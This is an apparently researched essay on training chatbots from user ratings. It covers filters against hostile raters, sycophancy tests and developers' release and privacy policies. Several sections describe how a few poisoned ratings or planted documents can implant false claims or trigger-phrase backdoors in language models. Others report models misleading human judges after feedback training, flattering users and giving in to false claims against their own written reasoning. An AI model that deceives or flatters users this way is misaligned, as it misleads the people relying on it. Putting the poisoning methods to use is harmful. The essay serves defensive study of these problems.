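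Some of the evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human judges about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The judges were not ordinary users, and the stakes were lower than in therapy talk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models on participants in the US, the UK and India, with real stakes in decisions about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative tactics and whether these change what people believe and do, but it doesn't test whether approval training teaches models the tactics.

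Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. They cite only two cases, and companion apps may attract vulnerable people no matter how developers train them.

The closest real counterpart to their loop is Meta's training on heart reactions, which made the assistant say goodbye too often and slightly increased safety violations on test prompts. But those results are averages, which would hide harm to a small group. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is no better evidence of targeting, because the flattery people noticed was widespread. A more direct test would compare a model's responses before and after training on real ratings, with separate results for users whose saved memories suggest they depend on the chatbot and for everyone else. A company with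 those memories and ratings could run this test on past conversations without exposing anyone to a new model.

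## Are hostile users easier to filter out than sincere ones?

Filters have worked better against people who mislead a chatbot on purpose than against sincere users. In the experiments with simulated users, who rated answers according to what they liked, no filter reliably kept the chatbot from learning harmful answers. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several filters against hostile users at Meta around the time the company opened BlenderBot 3 to the public. They reasoned that hostile users tend to misbehave repeatedly. Anyone can mislabel one message by accident, but someone who mislabels eight out of ten is either very careless or doing it deliberately.

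### Comparing each label with a prediction

The task was to train a safety classifier. Users supplied both the messages and the labels (safe or unsafe), and some users gave false labels. The most successful filter works in five steps:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a classifier on the others, and have it predict the labels of the messages it has not seen. Repeat this for every part, so that each user's label has a prediction to compare it with.
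3. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions. If the share is above a set threshold, discard everything from that user.
4. Go through the remaining users' messages and discard each one whose label disagrees with its prediction.
5. Train the final classifier on the messages that are left.

The classifier must not be trained on a label before predicting it, because it might reproduce a false one. If the threshold is 50%, a user whose labels disagree with the predictions on seven of ten messages loses all ten, while a user with two disagreements loses only those two.

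Ju and colleagues also tested a less drastic version, which gives each label a trust score:

score = α*f* + (1 − α)*g*.

Here *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of that probability over the same user's other messages, and α is the weight given to the single message. If the classifier is undecided about a message (*f* = 0.5) and α is 0.5, the label scores 0.7 when the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.35 when they average 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the first label and discard the second, even though the message is the same.

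These filters use predictions from a classifier trained on the users' own labels, with no separate record of which labels are correct. The method therefore depends on honest labels influencing the classifier more than false ones do.

### How well the filters worked

The researchers needed to know which labels were false to measure success, so they built a benchmark, SafetyMix, from messages that crowdworkers had already labelled. They assigned the messages to invented users and had a program falsify some of the labels. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. In the main test the other half mislabelled 80% of their messages, which made about 40% of all the labels false.

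The table gives the error rate of the final classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so random guessing would have an error rate of about 50%. For the last column, the researchers used their own answer key to remove the false labels.

| The other half of the users | No filter | Drop examples | Drop users | Drop both | Trust score | Perfect removal |
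|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Mislabel 80% of ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Mislabel 80% of difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
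| Submit only subtle abuse, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

In the main test, the best filter reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%. Perfect removal would have reduced it to 8%, so the filter achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement. Perfect removal would not have brought the rate back to 4% because it would have left less data to learn from.

Removing all of a user's examples was less effective by itself than removing individual examples. A hostile user who mislabels 80% of messages still labels 20% correctly, and the classifier can learn from those. Ju and colleagues conclude that information about users is crucial, but their results support this mainly for filters that also evaluate each message.

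The best filter found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it discarded were false. In a set with 80 false labels and 120 correct ones, it would remove about 66 false labels and 57 correct ones, reducing the share of false labels from 40% to 18%. A company with millions of ratings could tolerate losing nearly half of the correct ones if the losses were random, but if they all came from people who had noticed the same fault, the company would lose the evidence of that fault.

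Ju and colleagues then tried the approach on messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers tested how well two filters identified the messages judged poor. The trust score did better than a filter applied to each message separately, so people who write one bad message to a chatbot seem more likely to write another.

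This second test was easier in one respect because the scores came from a safety classifier already trained on other people's labels, so hostile users of BlenderBot 3 could not influence the standard the filter applied to them. The test also measured whether users' messages were bad, not whether their ratings were false. Meta's analysis of the same chatbot found that people who were rude to it often rated it honestly, so filtering out rude people would discard some honest ratings.

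### Subtle abuse labelled as safe

Every filter failed against users who submitted only subtle abuse and always labelled it safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21%, and the filters in the table raised it to between 28% and 38%. Another method, which keeps every message but blends its label with the classifier's prediction, only matched ordinary training.

Subtle abuse contains no swear words and is abusive only in its meaning. A remark such as "everyone was relieved when you left early" could pass for small talk. In this experiment the helpers submitted only ordinary messages, so the training data contained no subtle abuse with the correct label. A classifier trained on such data is likely to treat subtle abuse as safe. Its predictions for withheld messages of this kind therefore tend to match the hostile users' labels, and the filter doesn't flag them.

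The filter that dropped single examples caught only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of the examples it discarded were correctly labelled. The hostile users' labels had in effect become the standard for judging subtle abuse, so some of the helpers appeared to be the ones mislabelling it.

Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters may have performed poorly because the abuse was hard to recognise, all the false labels erred in the same direction, and no correctly labelled examples contradicted them.

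The paper does not settle why the filter that dropped whole users had the highest error rate, 38%, even though it discarded only false labels and found 63% of them. The researchers decided when to stop training by using a small set of messages from the same mixed group of users, and false labels in that set may have caused training to stop at the wrong point. The figures are also averages over ten runs, which could have differed widely.

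### How a few ratings can plant a falsehood

SafetyMix concerns labels for users' own messages. A thumbs-up judges an answer the chatbot wrote, but Hillel and colleagues at MIT showed that users can still teach a chatbot something specific this way. In their attack, someone with an ordinary account gets the model to produce a false answer some of the time and gives that answer a thumbs-up.

The researchers trained two open models with about 7 billion weights each, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, and reported results mainly for Zephyr. In the standard experiment, 10% of the 2,000 training examples came from the attack and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary judgements. They trained with KTO, the method for single ratings.

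On questions with two possible answers, the attack raised the share of false answers about an invented animal from 5% to 51%, and a stronger form raised it to 65%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also chose insecure code in 53% of cases. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so at 51% and 53% the attack had removed the model's preference for the right answer but had not clearly created a firm preference for the wrong one. The result for financial news is stronger, although the model was already unreliable on that subject.

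The attack was much less successful on open questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. The insecure code appeared in 60% of answers to programming tasks, but the false facts and news did not carry over to open questions with up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. When the researchers poisoned half of a set of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. They suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it can already write than to make it state a new fact.

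The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures were 11% for questions with two options and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to KTO's, but even if the 11% is an increase and not the final rate, it is far below KTO's increase of 46 to 60 points. DPO is vulnerable too, though apparently less so under these conditions.

A developer might not notice the attack, because scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. However, the researchers did not test commercial systems' safeguards and planted only a few kinds of content. They tried the first part of the attack on GPT-5, which produced the planted answer in 43% of trials, but did not train it on the resulting ratings.

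### Why more honest data may not help

Even at a large company, honest ratings may not outweigh a few false ones. In experiments on financial news, Hillel and colleagues found that the success of poisoning depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share. When they added 10,000 ordinary examples, 100 poisoned ones still produced a 73% success rate on questions with two options.

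A larger study found the same pattern in a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

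The researchers also planted examples in the later training that turns a model into an assistant. These examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed the request. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Unlike users who only rate answers, these attackers could write the training examples themselves. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive a realistic post-training process. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

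Clean data probably fails to dilute these attacks because it is unrelated to them. If a trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, no clean document teaches the model to respond to it normally. Similarly, Hillel and colleagues propose that ordinary ratings cannot cancel the planted claim because they have little to do with it.

If this explanation is right, obscure subjects are the most vulnerable to false claims. Ratings from thousands of people who have seen a popular film would weigh against a false claim about it, but there might be no honest feedback to offset one about a small company's safety record. Neither study tested this, because the clean data in both came from general collections rather than honest answers to the same questions.

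### Has this happened to a commercial assistant?

No published account appears to show that hostile ratings have corrupted a commercial assistant. Hillel and colleagues demonstrate their attack only in experiments. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI attributes part of the problem to ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and does not mention an attack.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Companies do not publish their rating logs, and a small attack on an obscure subject could easily go unnoticed, even by the company. An attacker would also have less incentive than someone trying to get a screenshot of an offensive reply, because the attacker has to wait for a new version and may never learn whether the company used the ratings.

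Hostile feedback is common in other products, though. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Elie Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes attacks on Gmail's spam filter in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He says Google recorded at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say whether any succeeded. He also reports that in 2017 users of 4chan, the message board behind much of the abuse of Tay, left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in app stores.

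Spammers make money if their emails get through, so they have a reason to keep trying. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product would have a similar motive.

Bursztein advises developers to limit how much of the training data can come from any one person or small group. This would work against the simplest form of the MIT attack, in which 200 poisoned ratings come from one account. With a limit of five ratings per person on the same subject, the attacker would need 40 accounts. That is harder but still possible, since Bursztein also describes a busy black market in accounts.

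### When the sincere majority is wrong

Limiting each person's ratings doesn't correct an error that most people share. Suppose 100 sincere users read an answer that praises a business plan but overlooks a fatal mistake in the costs. Eighty like the praise and press thumbs-up, while 20 notice the mistake and press thumbs-down. A correct answer would get the same ratings if 80 sincere users approved of it and 20 hostile users voted it down.

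| Answer | Why 80 users pressed thumbs-up | Why 20 users pressed thumbs-down | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering error | They enjoyed the praise | They noticed the mistake | Trust the 20 |
| Correct answer under attack | They found it useful | They wanted to corrupt the model | Ignore the 20 |

The attackers and the people who noticed the mistake gave identical ratings. A filter that uses only those ratings has to treat both groups the same, so it must be wrong about one of them. Checking each user's other ratings helps only if those ratings differ between the two groups.

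A filter that judges each example separately would fail once its classifier learned to predict approval for this kind of answer. If it discards every rating that disagrees with the prediction, it removes all 20 accurate ones. Ju and colleagues also tested a version that reverses suspicious labels instead of removing them, which here would turn 80 approvals into 100. A more cautious filter, which discards only ratings to which the classifier assigns a very low probability, might keep the 20, since the predicted chance of disapproval would be about one in five.

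Filtering out disapprovals also inflates an answer's score. Under the logistic formula used to train reward models, a flattering answer with 80 approvals and 20 disapprovals gets a score of about 1.4. If the filter removes 19 of the disapprovals, the score rises to about 4.4. The answer now looks almost universally popular, and reinforcement learning will push the model towards it much harder than the original ratings would.

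A filter that judges users takes longer to go wrong because it considers all of a person's ratings. Suppose each user disagrees with the classifier's prediction on 10% of ordinary answers, and the classifier always predicts approval for flattering errors. A user who notices the errors will disagree with all of those predictions of approval, while a user who enjoys the flattery will disagree with none of them.

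| Share of answers with a flattering error | Disagreement for a user who notices | Disagreement for a user who is flattered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 5% |

With a 30% threshold, the filter drops the accurate user when flattery affects more than about 22% of the answers she rates. It then discards all her ratings, including undisputed ones about code or recipes. As flattery becomes more common, the users who enjoy it look more reliable. If different people notice the error each time, no single user builds up enough disagreements to be excluded, but the filter for single examples can still remove their ratings.

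Studies of annotators, who are paid to label data for researchers and companies, have found that methods for detecting bad work can also flag sincere disagreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested filters for spammers, meaning annotators who give worthless labels, and found that these filters can instead remove people with minority opinions. Under most of the methods tested, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without making the filter any better at finding spammers. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) show how a standard statistical model can classify good annotators as bad when they systematically disagree with the majority.

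*NUTMEG* proposes a model that estimates separate answers for the majority and the minority. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, and it did about equally well for both groups. This would be useful if, say, two groups of users had different ideas of what counts as rude. It is less suitable for the mistake in the business plan, where both groups are judging the same costs and only one of them is right.

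*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons between two answers from ordinary users, estimating how attentive each user is, and filtering the data accordingly. This could remove people who click at random, but it would keep a user who reads both answers carefully and consistently chooses the more flattering one, because she is paying attention and her ratings accurately reflect her taste.

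The choice of filter can also change many of the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets used for training on human feedback. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The change does not by itself show which verdicts were right. Finding out requires examining the prompts by a standard that does not depend on which annotators remain.

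### What an outside standard can settle

In the business example, an accountant could check the costs and confirm that the 20 users were right, however many others had approved. Developers can also use a reliable source, a calculation or a program that tests whether code runs. The check's standard of correctness must not come from the ratings it is used to judge.

The SafetyMix experiments depended on such a standard. The researchers could tell that filtering had made the classifier worse against subtle abuse only because they had 1,000 messages with trustworthy labels. Bursztein similarly recommends a "golden dataset", a carefully chosen set of examples that a new version must classify correctly before release.

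Companies that employ annotators use the same idea to check people. They mix in golden questions, whose answers they already know, and see who gets them wrong. But *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that preference judgements often have no known correct answer, which makes their quality hard to assess. Reasonable people differ, for example, on whether an answer was too blunt for a nervous first-time founder, even though a developer can check whether a business plan adds up.

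Even where a correct answer exists, excluding the users who got it wrong would be a poor remedy, because it would remove 80 of the 100 people in the example, and their ratings may be good evidence about clarity or tone. The developer would do better to overrule their approval of this particular answer. Excluding a hostile user does make sense, because that user's next rating is likely to be false as well.

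Users' motives are not always easy to separate. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of real conversations, found on manual inspection that people tend to praise a chatbot for answering inappropriate requests that it arguably should have refused. Refusal rates did not differ much between conversations with positive and negative feedback, so whether the chatbot refused was not the main reason for people's reactions. But someone who thanks a chatbot for a harmful answer may be entirely sincere, because he got what he wanted, and training on his feedback would still teach the model to give harmful answers.

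### Hostile users who imitate ordinary ones

The comparison so far overstates how well filters catch hostile users, because most of those in SafetyMix made little effort to hide. They mislabelled most of their messages or gave everything the same label. *Balancing Quality and Variation* found that most real spammers label much like high-quality annotators, and that the minority whom filters can reliably identify tend to behave in a fixed way. Someone who wanted to corrupt a chatbot would have more reason to be careful than these spammers, who wanted to be paid for little work.

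An attacker with 50 accounts could have each one give 20 ordinary ratings and two false ones, both in favour of the same false claim. That would produce 100 poisoned ratings, the number that had a measurable effect in the MIT experiments on financial news, though only on questions with two options.

These accounts would be hard to filter out because sincere users also disagree with any standard quite often. In the BlenderBot 3 data, paid raters disagreed with about 30% of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the 20 ordinary ratings from each of the attacker's accounts had the same rate of disagreement, each account would have about eight disagreements out of 22, six from the ordinary ratings and two from the false ones. About a third of sincere users with 22 ratings would have at least that many by chance, so a threshold low enough to exclude the attacker would also exclude many sincere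 users.

To imitate sincere users, an attacker has to submit ten useful ratings from each account for every false one, and all the accounts have to support the same claim. A developer who notices the chatbot repeating a falsehood can look up who approved it, and might find 50 accounts that are all a week old or that rated the same answers on the same afternoon. If the error were one that flatters users, the same search would return a large share of the chatbot's ordinary users, who have no connection with one another and have broken no rule.

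## Which safeguards limit flattery learned from feedback?

A developer can limit flattery by collecting better information from users, giving their approval less influence in training, or refusing to release a version that flatters too much. Banning the users who reward flattery isn't practical, because most ordinary users like praise.

### Asking for more than a thumbs-up

When users give a reason for a rating, the developer can check it, for example by looking up a date that a user says is wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs new models on past conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and checks whether the new model repeats it. GPT-6 Astra repeated these errors much less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But asking for a reason makes the form longer, which puts some people off rating at all, and users who believe a compliment won't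 report it as an error.

Asking again later can catch what the user missed at first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating at the end of a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen, and that the chatbot can change this expectation. A shopping assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution earns a good rating until the television arrives. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate them:

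1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A second language model works out what would happen next, such as whether the television meets the customer's needs. It does not see what the chatbot claimed.
3. The simulated customer learns the outcome and compares this conversation with another one. Training favours the chatbot's behaviour in the preferred conversation.

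False promises no longer help the chatbot, because the outcome doesn't depend on them.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option was $800 scored 0.8.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
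|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between these chatbots.

The method is harder to apply to flattery because a program can look up a television's resolution but can't reliably simulate what will happen if a user confronts her sister. On a public sycophancy test, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight ratings lowered it to 0.667, a small improvement.

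In its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" but did not say how it would measure this. Return visits would be a poor measure, because the flattering version did well on them. Ratings given in hindsight at least let users consider how the advice turned out.

Experts can judge answers that users can't judge well, but their time is expensive. Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 suggests that a few paid judgements can be as useful as many user ratings. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, though OpenAI measured this itself, by its own standards.

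Better data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) write in *FIGS* that nobody has yet established a way to fix it in training, and they cite experiments in which models learned it even from carefully filtered data.

### Reducing the reward for flattery

In the earlier business plan example, the flattering answer earned the higher total when the weight on approval was above 0.6. The simplest remedy is to lower that weight. Meta's results with heart reactions support this, since the assistant lost less helpfulness with a weight of 0.1 than with 0.3. But a low weight also discards useful information, because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. And a weight that is safe today may be too high after the developer changes another reward.

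A cap limits the approval score any answer can receive. If the limit is 0.5, the accurate answer keeps its approval score of 0.4, while the flattering one drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The flattering answer then gets the higher total reward only if approval has a weight above 3. However, training can no longer distinguish a well-liked answer from an exceptionally well-liked one. OpenAI doesn't mention a cap in its accounts of its reward signals, so the case for one here rests only on arithmetic.

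A separate penalty targets flattery more directly. A grader scores each answer for sycophancy, and the training program subtracts that score, multiplied by a weight, from the total. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.5 for sycophancy and the accurate one scores 0. Without the penalty, with a weight of 0.7 on approval and β at 0.1, the model gave the flattering answer 62% of the time. Penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.7 lower this to 38% and 5%, respectively.

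When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model's responses were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

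This is promising evidence from a real product, but OpenAI measured the results itself and called the live figures preliminary. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the penalty contributed. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader in training and to measure the improvement. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to flatter in ways the grader doesn't detect. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their own automated judge as a reward.

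### Stopping a bad release

A developer can set a limit on flattery before testing and hold back any version that exceeds it. Detecting small increases takes many test conversations. If the old version flatters users in 5% of conversations and the new one in 7%, the developer needs about 2,200 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The limit should also stay fixed across versions, because a developer who compares each version only with the last could accept five increases of two percentage points, for a total of ten.

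Expert testers can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for, as they did before the GPT-4o release. That case doesn't show how often experts would object to a good version, and a launch decision based on taste is hard to defend when the figures are favourable. Opt-in testing gives outsiders time to describe what bothers them, though the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts.

Rollback limits the damage after the other safeguards have failed, but it can't undo the effects on people who already used the faulty version. It also requires a good earlier version, and the one OpenAI restored in April 2025 was probably sycophantic too.

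On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised seven changes to its release process. Its later system cards (public reports on safety testing) show what happened to most of them.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Treat problems such as deception or personality as grounds for blocking a launch | Mixed. OpenAI introduced blocking alignment tests before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, but released an August 2026 update despite a worse self-harm result |
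| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | OpenAI published results for GPT-5. The August 2026 card has no section on sycophancy |
| Improve automated tests and A/B tests | Kept in part. A/B tests of GPT-5 measured sycophancy as well as approval, and later tests simulate long conversations |
| Test models better against the Model Spec | Kept in part. The August 2026 card includes tests based on its rules for teenagers |
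| Offer some versions to volunteers first | Unclear |
| Give hands-on trials more weight | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Largely kept. The Decoder reported an announcement about readability changes, and the August 2026 card lists several worse results |

The August 2026 update is the clearest test of the first promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results from simulated conversations in which another model plays a troubled and deliberately difficult user. In the self-harm conversations, the share of ChatGPT's messages that broke the safety rules rose from 3.3% with the June version to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It said it would keep monitoring.

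In May 2025 OpenAI had committed to blocking launches based on such indirect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The 2026 decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025 because the live experiment measured harmful answers as well as approval. But a small live trial can easily miss rare harm, which is why developers simulate it.

The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also covers mental health but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results, but outsiders can't use these cards to check whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

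### How sycophantic are the newest models?

Independent tests of 2026 models found a lot of sycophancy, especially in long conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user who was certain of something false, such as that traffic lights weigh cars, and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. A second set of conversations started from questions that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model gave in and asserted the user's claim as its own view. It also counts the few cases where a model didn't give the correct position at the start.

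| Kind of claim | Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% |
| False fact | GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% |
| Stereotype | Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% |
| Stereotype | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures. These rates reflect unusual pressure, since few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have biased its own results, although a human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

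Some models in the study write out their reasoning, and in 50 to 89% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, that reasoning contained the correct position. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of the failures. In the traffic light conversation, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and included a plan for a correction, but its reply left the correction out.

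Pulipaka and colleagues tested models in more ordinary situations, such as a team lead who wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. A simulated user sent five messages, adapting them to the model's replies. An automated judge then checked the whole conversation for unjustified agreement, praise or blame. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, close to the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most, at 64.4%. Five of the eight models failed roughly half the scenarios or more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was probably one of them, because the three models with lower rates seem to be GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 (26.2%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (42.3%).

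These rates don't estimate how often people meet flattery in daily use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, if only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. The sycophancy rates also varied by three to five points across repeated tests.

Other tests give much lower figures. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found sycophancy rates at or near zero on *SycophancyEval*, an older test, for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and concluded that the test had become too easy for current models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stated positions. All eight closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, did so on at most 17.5% of topics, and more capable models did so less often. A model can do well on a short test and still give in to a persistent user, so scores from different tests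 can't be compared directly.

The evidence on change over time also conflicts. OpenAI reported a large fall in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend across models released since 2024. Every model it tested gave users more considerations in favour of their view than against it. Both findings could be true, because one compares two OpenAI models and the other covers many developers. The 2026 study also found that 64.8% of models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. If OpenAI's improvement was large, it may have started from an unusually high level of sycophancy.

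### What a good score can hide

GPT-5's low sycophancy score in August 2025 didn't show how well it responded to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that emotional dependence and distress were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. Two months later it introduced tests for them and reported the large reduction in poor responses, so the August model must have been giving many responses that OpenAI considered inadequate.

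Testing a model on business plans and poems can't show how it answers someone who hears radio signals in the walls. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but those simulations don't measure everyday flattery.

A safeguard can also make a model less pleasant to talk to. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. Agreeing would be sycophantic, but a physics lecture that ignored the humiliation would also fail the user. The researchers therefore ran 110 further scenarios to test whether models acknowledged people's feelings accurately and respected their choices. They tested each model with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told it to put accuracy first. Four models, including the two below, also got a balanced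 prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth.

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Failures to respond to the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |

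The accuracy prompt also made other models fail to respond to the person more often. The failure rate rose from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About half of these failures were serious, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. Every model still changed its position when the user supplied good evidence, though these scenarios may have been too easy to reveal stubbornness.

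OpenAI considers system prompts less effective than changes in post-training, but in this experiment a prompt removed almost 90% of Astra's sycophancy failures. The effect might fade in longer conversations, since the test conversations ended after five user messages. The researchers also tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

A colder model can also anger users, as happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, though the sycophancy penalty may not have been the cause. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would have preferred the accuracy prompt for all eight models, including the one that, with that prompt, failed to respond properly to the person in two out of five scenarios.

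## Why was real-time learning dropped while learning from approval continued?

Testing a new version for flattery takes time, and real-time learning leaves no time between a change and its release. Developers of the large assistants now train them in batches, but still train them on both what users write and how users judge the responses. Since Tay, developers have had to decide both when a chatbot learns from people and what it learns from them, and a reason for one decision may not explain the other.

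### What developers take from users today

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers, most of them as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The entries for ChatGPT and Claude in this table come from newer documents by OpenAI and Anthropic.

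| Assistant | Does the developer train on chats by default? | Can users opt out? | Do its policies allow training on ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, for personal accounts | Yes | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | Yes | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Yes, but not by a clear route | Yes |
| Meta AI | Yes | Unspecified | Unspecified |
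| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Yes | Unspecified |
| Nova (Amazon) | A notice in the chat window allows it | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Anthropic is the most recent company to change its position. Until September 2025, it trained on a user's chats only if that person had opted in. It then gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose a setting, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Anthropic describes the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on the chats of anyone who doesn't disable the setting. Anthropic keeps those chats for five years and other users' chats for 30 days.

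Rating an answer can override the opt-out setting. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation when a user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's account and may then train on it.

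These rules affect which conversations the developers see. OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data by default, so its ratings probably come mainly from people using ChatGPT in their private lives. If users have opted out, OpenAI receives only the conversations in which they rated something. Both rules could give personal and emotional exchanges more influence than their share of overall use would, though neither company publishes the figures needed to check this.

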